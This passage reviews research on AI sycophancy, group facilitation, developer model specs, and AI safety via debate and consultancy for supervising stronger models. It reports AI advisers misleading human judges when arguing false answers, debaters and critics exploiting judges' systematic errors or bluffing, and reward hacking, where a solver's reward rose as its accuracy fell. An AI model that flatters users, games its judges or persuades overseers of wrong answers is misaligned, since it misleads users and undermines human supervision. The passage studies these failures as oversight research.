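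In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had said little, or play devil's advocate by raising an alternative when the group was agreeing too quickly. After each new message, it scored how helpful each intervention would be from 0 to 100 and sent the highest-scoring one if it scored above 70. It had no access to the candidates' ratings.

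| Facilitation | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

The odds of success with either kind of facilitation were about 2.7 times the odds without it. This difference is large, but its size is uncertain because there were so few groups (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28).

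Dissent may have contributed only part of the gain. Almost everyone with a facilitator received a summary, and most also met the devil's advocate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Facilitated groups also sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement, and their members were much more likely to vote the same way. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, the facilitator may have helped partly by persuading a dissenting member to vote for that candidate.

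The task also suited a devil's advocate unusually well. Only one of the three members had a list that pointed to the best candidate, so a group that agreed before sharing its information was likely to be wrong. Many real groups agree quickly because the answer is obvious, and interrupting them would mostly slow them down. The AI intervened when the group agreed quickly, without judging whether the group was wrong, so its success elsewhere would depend on how often quick agreement is mistaken.

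Participants preferred a facilitator that addressed the whole group to one that messaged them privately. Some disliked the idea that the AI was telling their partners different things. Córdova and colleagues did not test whether the groups later made better decisions without help, and they warn that groups might become less able to organise themselves if they get used to having an AI do it.

### Questions and first answers

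Questions usually cause less offence than objections and leave more of the reasoning to the user, which makes them useful when the model is unsure or the user wants to learn. They are a poor substitute for objections when the model is confident and the stakes are high. Someone about to take a dangerous dose of a medicine needs to be told that it is dangerous, and "Have you checked the label?" might not make that clear. A question can also disguise an objection. "Don't you think that's a little risky?" expresses disagreement without giving a reason the user could check.

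A chatbot can also ask for the user's own answer before giving one. The user then has to think about the problem first, and her answer shows what she believes and why. Without that information, the chatbot can only offer general arguments.

If the user writes down her answer first, a sycophantic model can simply agree with it, as in the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths. She may also feel committed to her answer and defend it. A developer could reduce the first problem by having the model work out its own answer before it sees hers. To reduce the second, the model could also ask her to rate her confidence, so that she can register doubts from the start.

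It is hard to say how much it helps users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the hiring experiment, every participant made an initial choice before the chat, including those without a facilitator. In every version of the conspiracy experiments, participants described their beliefs and evidence first. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to let some people see the AI's view before forming their own.

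### What developers say they want

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a long public document called the Model Spec. The October 2025 version, as OpenAI (2025) published it, describes the ideal assistant as a "firm sounding board" that is willing to disagree respectfully and challenge the user's thinking. How it should respond depends on the question:

- On factual questions, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support.
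- On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference.
- On moral questions, it should generally give context and the main perspectives without taking a side. Fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are an exception, and it should clearly call them wrong.
- On big life decisions, it should support the user's autonomy. If someone wonders whether a relationship is over, it should help them think and not answer for them.

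These categories largely match what the decision rule recommends, but the Model Spec allows less persuasion. Even where there is no valid opposing view, the assistant should not try to persuade the user to give up a theory that has no factual support, though it may explain that the support is lacking. If the user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind," the assistant should argue in favor of taxes, because the user has asked it to.

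A model that informs users without trying to persuade them may change their views almost as much. Costello and colleagues found that an AI told only to inform people reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by about as much as one told to persuade them. Informing is also safer if the AI turns out to be wrong, provided that it presents the evidence fairly.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because users often take a mistake for granted while asking about something else, and a model can answer the question fluently without addressing it.

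Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should give honest assessments even when they are unwelcome and avoid flattery, but generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. The constitution also discourages reliance that users would not endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for help with code may want only a working program or may want to learn to write it, and these call for different help. Of the positions described here, this comes closest to distinguishing between giving users a better answer now and helping them reason better later.

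Models do not always follow the aims their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how the models should behave, using other AI models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20% across providers. The statements cover many kinds of behaviour besides disagreement. For example, GPT-4.1 broke a guideline about being "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, which could easily mislead someone asking about a risky plan.

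### How much control users should have

OpenAI leaves much of when and how its models contest a user's view to the user. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* describes the rule against sycophancy in the February 2025 Model Spec as a default that users could override. ChatGPT's settings also let people choose its style and adjust its warmth.

There are good reasons for giving users this control. They know whether they want to learn, finish a task or talk through a bad day, and an objection that helps with one can get in the way of another. The students who worked with an AI peer differed sharply in how much pushback they wanted, and those who preferred the accommodating version produced more varied arguments with it. People also tend to find unrequested help more threatening than help they asked for. And an adult can fairly ask for encouragement on a hobby novel without also getting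 a list of its faults.

Personalised settings might also improve decisions. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment in progress at MIT that distinguishes "numerical" sycophancy, in which the AI shifts its answer towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, meaning flattery and reassurance. The researchers want to find out how much of each kind benefits different users. They suggest that an unconfident new employee might do better with encouragement, while an experienced manager might trust plain facts more. They have not yet reported results.

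The main argument against leaving the choice to users is that the people who most need an objection often don't know it. Someone who is sure of a false belief sees no reason to turn on a setting that would challenge it. Users also tend to prefer agreeable chatbots and may mistake them for unbiased ones, so they can end up choosing a less neutral chatbot because it seems more neutral.

Flattering a user can also harm other people. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received affirmation were less willing to repair a relationship than those who received disapproval. Even if a user accepts the risk of flattery, her partner or colleague has not agreed to it.

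The user does not always choose which side an AI argues. The Model Spec allows a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models to have the assistant argue from one side, such as opposition to affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know this. An AI following such instructions would contest a user's view regardless of the evidence, and the user might mistake its objections for independent advice.

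The decision rule suggests a way to divide control. The user mostly decides how much she values a correct answer, whether she wants to learn and how much friction she will tolerate. She could reasonably ask for hints, blunt criticism or no interruptions until she has finished a draft. But the model should estimate the chance that she is wrong from the evidence, and her preferences give it no reason to change that estimate. The hobby novelist could ask for encouragement and get it, but if she asked whether the book was ready to send to publishers, the model would give the same assessment it would have given without the warm tone.

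## Debate and single-adviser persuasion before human judges

A model that contests users' views only when those views are probably wrong has to assess the evidence well and report it honestly. People who supervise an AI more capable than they are can't assume it does either. When it contradicts them, they may be unable to tell whether it has found their mistake or made one of its own. Debate adds a second AI that wins by exposing flaws in the first one's case.

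### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method for training AI on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Two AIs receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information.
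5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training makes both better at winning.

In one example of debate, two AIs advise a judge on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second AI replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh both points, even though she might not have thought of either herself.

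The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, an AI that argues for the truth will usually win, and training will reward honesty. Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose an AI claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. Those two figures have to add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After about 20 such steps, the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime without counting the rest.

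Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect debaters and a suitable judge, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. A judge who only checks a single AI's answer is limited to NP, which computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

The judge in the proof is an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges would accept a false statement they already believed, whatever the opposing debater said. They suggested taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, or teaching people to judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a problem that could affect even a careful judge. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the false step.

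### A single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate, to show what the second debater contributes. In consultancy, the judge questions a single consultant, who is assigned one of two answers at random and so argues for the wrong one about half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which an AI may learn to sound right on questions its raters can't check.

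If the consultant opposes the judge's first answer, nobody else is there to point out what it omits. A coin toss decided which side it argues, so its opposition is no evidence that she is wrong, and she has only its arguments to go by. In a debate, one AI always opposes her answer, so the opposition is again no evidence, but another AI defends the answer.

### Experiments with a hidden text

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments. Under the second study's simpler scoring rule, judges who had read both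 rounds were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who had seen only quotations from the text. Both groups could also look at the text for a few minutes, so they may not have needed the arguments much.

In a study by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the science-fiction story being debated. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had read it and could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, which had a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% and 80%, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for a wrong answer.

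Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

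The gains therefore came where debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't read. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. The judges also started with almost no opinion because they hadn't read the story. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%.

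### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. They gave a first verdict and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then gave a final verdict. Judges could question the AIs, which had reference sources to cite.

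Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates. It fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over the same number of consultancies, a net loss of only six correct verdicts.

When the consultant disagreed with the judge's first verdict, the judge's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Whether contradiction by an AI makes people less accurate depends on how often the AI is wrong. Consultants argued for the false side in 230 of the 448 sessions, about half, as intended, but in 140 (63%) of the 223 sessions where they disagreed with the judge. Most first verdicts were right, so a consultant with a randomly chosen side was usually wrong when it disagreed with one.

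| Consultant argued for | Judge's first verdict | Sessions | Final verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true side | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The true side | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The false side | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| The false side | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

When a truthful consultant contradicted judges who were wrong, about three-quarters of them changed to the right answer, while a false consultant misled about half of the judges who were right. Judges could therefore tell good objections from bad ones to some extent, but more of them started out right than wrong, so more could be misled than corrected.

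Taking agreement and disagreement together, judges were right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant argued for the true side and 37% of sessions where it argued for the false side. At these rates, judges would do as well with a single adviser as with the debates if the adviser argued for the true side about 70% of the time, assuming they responded to it in the same way. Many AI advisers are more reliable than that on everyday questions. Consultancy tests what happens when the judge can't count on such reliability, so its results don't describe ordinary use of a chatbot.

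In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's advantage over consultancy, which they emphasise, was therefore 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, and the latter could be due to chance.

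### Unfamiliar science and related questions

Each judge in that study assessed several claims, so one session may have affected the next. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave each person a single debate or consultancy. Its experiments had 507 human participants, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both for and against. The topics were developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Neither the debaters nor the consultant had a hidden text to quote from.

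Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. This divided them into those with a true general belief and those with a false one. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted these beliefs. The true one might be that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one that it only funded research and gave up. After three rounds of argument, most participants answered the specific question again.

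A separate group read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after reading a debate about the American ban, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

| | Consultancy | Debate, same question | Debate, related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 | 89 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
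| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Went from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Went from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.7% | 20.2% |
| Average confidence before and after | 57.4 and 73.4 | 58.2 and 67.9 | 53.1 and 57.1 |

Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after a debate on the same question (p = .028). On the related question, accuracy could not be distinguished from chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the two debate groups finished with almost the same accuracy. This evidence is weak, since the true difference could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction.

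Any carry-over also has a simple explanation. The researchers told the debaters to argue consistently from their general statement, so a reader who became convinced that supersonic airliners had existed could work out which account of the accident was more likely. That is a useful inference from a new belief, but it doesn't show that she had become better at judging arguments.

### A low starting point

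Judges in the same-question debates started at 41.3% accuracy, which is below chance, while consultancy judges started at 51.3%. The gap arose mostly among people with a false general belief. Among them, 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group first chose the true specific statement. A low start leaves more room to improve, and the accuracy of people who had merely guessed badly would tend to move back towards 50% if they guessed again.

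The changes in individual judges' answers suggest that drift does not fully explain the results. In the debate group, 4 of the 38 judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who had been wrong switched to the right one. Random guessing would have produced similar rates in both directions. The rates were similar in the consultancy group, where 18 of 41 switched away from the right answer and 16 of 39 switched to it. If both groups had started at exactly 50% and switched at these rates, debate judges would have finished at about 62% and consultancy judges at about 49%.

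The unequal start affects the headline figure, since the gain from 50% would have been 12 points instead of 16. The final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, also differ by less than the changes do, and with groups this small, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. Although debate helped, people who are right 58% of the time are still poor judges. Those who began with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time after the debate.

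### Confidence

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate, while debate raised it by 10 points and also improved their accuracy. In the COVID-19 study, judges were overconfident under both methods but better calibrated with debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy.

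A supervisor could therefore act only on verdicts that judges are sure of and send the rest for further checking. Carro and colleagues tested this with people who answered a question just after reading a debate about it. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were right. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. In Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges could rely on verified quotations, dropping verdicts below 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% and kept 65% of the questions.

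Filtering makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but a quarter of the most confident ones in the science debates were still wrong. An AI trained on wrong verdicts will learn from whatever persuaded the judges who gave them.

### Several judges

Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote. Carro and colleagues tried one by taking people who had read the same debate and afterwards sorting them into groups of three. Majority accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

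Part of this larger gain comes from voting itself. If each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three independent judges are each right 58% of the time, their majority vote is right about 62% of the time, but if each is right 42% of the time, the vote is right only about 38% of the time. Voting therefore enlarges the measured improvement when judges start below chance and finish above it. It also doesn't correct a mistaken belief that most judges share.

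In another experiment, small groups of judges discussed a debate for three to ten minutes after reading it, but this did not measurably improve their accuracy. Reading the debate had raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although this gain did not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2%, while average confidence had risen from 65.8 to 71.1. People who instead discussed the question with two AI models gained about three points in accuracy, which could be due to chance.

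In the groups Trouche and colleagues studied, by contrast, discussion helped many more people solve a logic puzzle. A member who has solved such a puzzle can show the others why the answer must be right. Logic alone can't settle whether the United States banned supersonic flights, and the judges had already read the same arguments.

### Weaker AI judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers want weaker AI models to judge debates between stronger ones. The results so far are mixed. In the hidden-text experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were right 76% of the time after debates and 54% after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged COVID-19 debates about as accurately as people did. Its accuracy reached 78.5% when it played a person with a given background and beliefs and the debaters knew that background.

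In the science debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right in 83.3% of debates when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

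Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards the belief it was assigned. Among copies with a false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11.0% to 21.0% after a consultancy. People with a false belief improved after debates, so these models are poor substitutes for biased human judges. The models had instructions to respond from their assigned perspective but to revise it for strong enough reasons, and some models may just have stayed in character.

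The results are probably mixed because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models could already answer most of the questions in the science debates, whereas no judge in the hidden-text experiments could know what was in the story. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise found that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. Debates meet that condition more often when the judge is a person who knows little about the subject than when the judge is an AI trained on much the same material as the debaters.

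### What a second side changes

In both recent experiments with people, debate helped judges keep right answers more than it helped them correct wrong ones. In the science experiment, about 11% of the judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. Among judges who started out wrong, similar proportions corrected themselves, 35% after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also found that fewer judges switched from right to wrong after a debate, at every level of initial confidence, while the rates of correction did not differ significantly.

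Judges changed their answers less often after debates, but they were more selective, giving up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. A method that simply discouraged people from changing their minds would also have protected right answers, but it would have corrected fewer mistakes.

A truthful consultant that contradicts the judge can correct more mistakes than a debate does. In the COVID-19 study, it corrected about 75% of wrong verdicts, whereas debates corrected between 33% and 62%, depending on how confident the judge had been. In a debate, one side defended the judge's mistaken answer, which presumably kept some people from giving it up. But a debate also gives the judge's answer a defender when it is right. That protection is worth the missed corrections when the judge doesn't know whether to trust the adviser, and much less so when she has good evidence that the adviser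 is reliable.

The second side probably helps by supplying what the first leaves out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. An opponent's silence also helps the judge, because a claim that a capable opponent doesn't challenge is more likely to be true.

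The debaters may not need to answer each other for this to work. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a separate case for each answer, and neither adviser responds to the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that an earlier study of AI debate found this to be the strongest of the methods it compared with debate. If most of the benefit comes from having both cases, a chatbot could provide much of it by setting out the best evidence on each side. The experiments by Rahman and by Carro and colleagues can't settle this, because they compared debate only with a single consultant.

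Debate may also change how people handle being contradicted. A judge who disagrees with a consultant has to either defend her view herself (competitive regulation) or give in to a partner who seems to know more (protective regulation). In a debate, an AI defends her view for her, which could leave her freer to examine both answers. This would fit the research on human peers, but none of these experiments measured how judges handled the disagreement.

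### Whether judges learn anything they can use later

Judges might learn about the subject, become better at judging debates, or start to look for the other side of a question when they are alone. The experiments give little information about any of these effects.

Only the related-question test went beyond the claim under debate. Participants took it immediately afterwards, and it covered the same general topic, so at most it shows that they applied a new belief to a related question. The conspiracy experiments suggest that beliefs changed by factual dialogue can last for two months, but nobody has checked whether verdicts reached after a debate last as long.

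Practice might improve judging. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after each session so they could adjust their strategy, and their two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. This could reflect natural ability, since the study did not compare judges with and without feedback. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback after the initial training to limit learning during the test. That was sensible for measuring debate as a method of supervision, but it removed one of the things most likely to improve the judges' performance.

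A judge who improves with practice might still depend on the debaters to find every objection. In the Chilean classrooms, only the counterarguments that pupils produced themselves were linked to larger gains, and a debate judge mostly reads counterarguments produced by the debaters. To test whether judges learn to produce their own, researchers could ask them to write down the best case for each side before the debate begins, then have them assess new claims without AI some weeks later.

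## What the findings imply for supervising stronger AI

A judge's wrong verdict matters more when it is used to train an AI than when it only lowers a score in an experiment, because it rewards the argument that produced it and the AI learns to make more like it. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges finished with the wrong answer in about 63% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the false side. Had those verdicts been used for training, misleading arguments would have been rewarded in most of those sessions. An AI trained this way learns whatever wins the judge over, which may be sounding knowledgeable or agreeing with the judge. Approval ratings may already be teaching chatbots to agree with their users.

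*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that a judge does more harm by accepting a wrong answer, which teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, than by rejecting a right one, which only withholds a reward.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

An AI under real supervision will probably be right most of the time, unlike the consultants in debate experiments, and the supervisor may know its answer. *Confirmation bias* reports two studies of this situation, in which participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

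In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer and a probability, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. The model was a March 2023 version, old and weak by current standards. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

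Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the AI's original answers. The probability they gave those answers rose from 53% to 81%. They showed some discernment: on average, they multiplied the odds they gave the AI's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Final accuracy was 73% among people who had read both arguments and 69% among those who had not, and the planned test found no reliable benefit. But the arguments made people more cautious about the AI's answer, and when that answer was wrong, those who had read them were more accurate (p < .001). This comparison was exploratory, but it covers the cases supervision is meant to catch. Average accuracy can hide such a benefit when the AI is usually right.

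In 72 cases, participants reached the right answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. In another 20, the AI supported the right answer this time. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a stronger model whose answers are consistent.

The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 similar questions over several weeks. They recorded an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so neither group did better than someone who accepted all its answers.

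People were more confident in the AI's answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that people treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. But people without expertise might have found misleading evidence even if they had never seen the AI's answer.

A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more (a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw only the AI's answer), and two of them beat all 106 main participants. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect the narrow spread in the main study if most participants adopted the AI's answers, including its mistakes. That is a serious problem for supervision, because a judge who has copied a model's error can't help correct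 it.

Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and people working alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their data and finds that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model did worse. Participants may have done well overall by giving their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy helps less as models become able to answer every question their supervisors can.

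### Debate as a training signal

These studies measured human verdicts but did not train a model on them. An experiment with an AI judge shows that training on verdicts can make wrong answers more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems, using a format that suppressed reasoning and so kept its accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

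Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. Each round of training worked as follows:

1. A model based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solves a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. The same model, in the role of critic, reads the solution and argues against it, with a limit of 50 to 150 words.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
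4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

The correct answers were used only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy then stayed near that peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

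The critic gradually became something close to a contrarian AI. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. The judge therefore had to rely on reasons it could check. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

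Other recent work looks at what the debaters are trained to do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives an example in which debate produces many mistakes if each debater minimises its worst-case loss, but few if each minimises regret. Regret is how much worse a debater does than it could have done with another strategy. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a method in which a model answers objections generated by a copy of itself. Training applies only to the answers, so the objector is never rewarded for winning. The method needs problems with known answers, which supervisors of stronger AI will often lack.

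### Errors that a debater can exploit

If a judge makes mistakes at random, no type of argument benefits consistently. But a systematic error, such as a preference for claims that sound familiar, favors the same kind of bad argument each time, so a debater can learn to use that argument through training. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues in which such errors could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of diverse judges as a remedy.

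Adding judges doesn't help much if they share the same weakness. Zhou counted an answer as accepted only if three models from different developers all accepted it. They still accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although the training had targeted only one of the three. Zhou suggests that all three responded to how plausible an answer looked. Judges therefore need to make different mistakes, and choosing them from different developers doesn't guarantee that.

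People have systematic weaknesses too, and the tendency to move towards the AI's answer may be one of them. None of these experiments trained a debater against human judges, so they can't show how quickly it would learn to exploit such weaknesses. But Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wen and colleagues that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but wrong.

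### Debaters stronger than the judge

A critic that knows more than the judge may still be unable to convince the judge of the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested debate on programming and logic problems, using five pairs of AIs in which the debater was stronger than the judge. The AIs only labelled answers as right or wrong, and nobody trained a model on the labels. Debate improved the labels in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

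In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims, so judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. One of these judges checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one. This behaviour resembles protective regulation in people. The results suggest that debate helps when the critic is better at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks its claims, but five pairs are too few to establish this.

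A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and later rebuttals added little. Rebuttals were more useful during training when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The solver learned to exploit the weakened judge faster, but letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy almost back to its level in debates with the normal judge. The arguments were less encouraging, because the critic often bluffed and the solver responded with emphatic and accusatory language.

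In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to set the critic's rewards. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. A more capable critic may therefore be of limited use to a judge who is stubborn or can't follow its explanation.

### Judges who change over many cases

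A judge may put less thought into later verdicts than earlier ones. In the training runs without a critic, the judge's written reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge model never changed, so the solutions it was reading must have caused the decline.

A human judge would be open to the same influence, and could also get tired or come to trust the AI. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who approves all its answers without reading them will be right in 95 of 100 cases, and may never learn about the other five. Unaided accuracy declined in the four-week news study, which is some reason for concern, though the AI may not have caused the decline.

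Supervisors could mix in cases with known answers, including wrong answers that look convincing, and track how many of the wrong answers judges catch each week. Telling judges the results might also keep them alert. Both suggestions are extrapolations, because these experiments did not follow human judges through long periods of oversight.

### Verifying a claim through repeated checks

A supervisor doesn't always have to evaluate an argument as a whole. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can accept an AI's claim after a series of small checks, even if the AI is trying to deceive them. The main conditions are:

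1. The claim is definitely true or false and stays the same throughout.
2. Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI replies.
3. The person has a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly.
4. The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough, has time to collect it, and rejects the claim if any check fails.

For a true claim to pass, the AI must also reliably supply the information that each check requires.

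Let q be the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, c the lowest probability that the person performs it correctly, and a the lowest probability that an honest AI answers adequately. Over n checks,

P(accept a false claim) ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time (q = 0.5), and the person and the AI each do their part correctly 99% of the time (a = c = 0.99).

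| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 98.0% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

A supervisor who wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones needs exactly five checks. Fewer checks let through too many false claims, while more give true claims too many chances to fail by accident.

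Weak checks can make the method impractical. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule that must satisfy 100 requirements, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once. If the schedule violates only one, checking a requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the violation. An organiser who performs checks correctly 90% of the time would need 332 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once.

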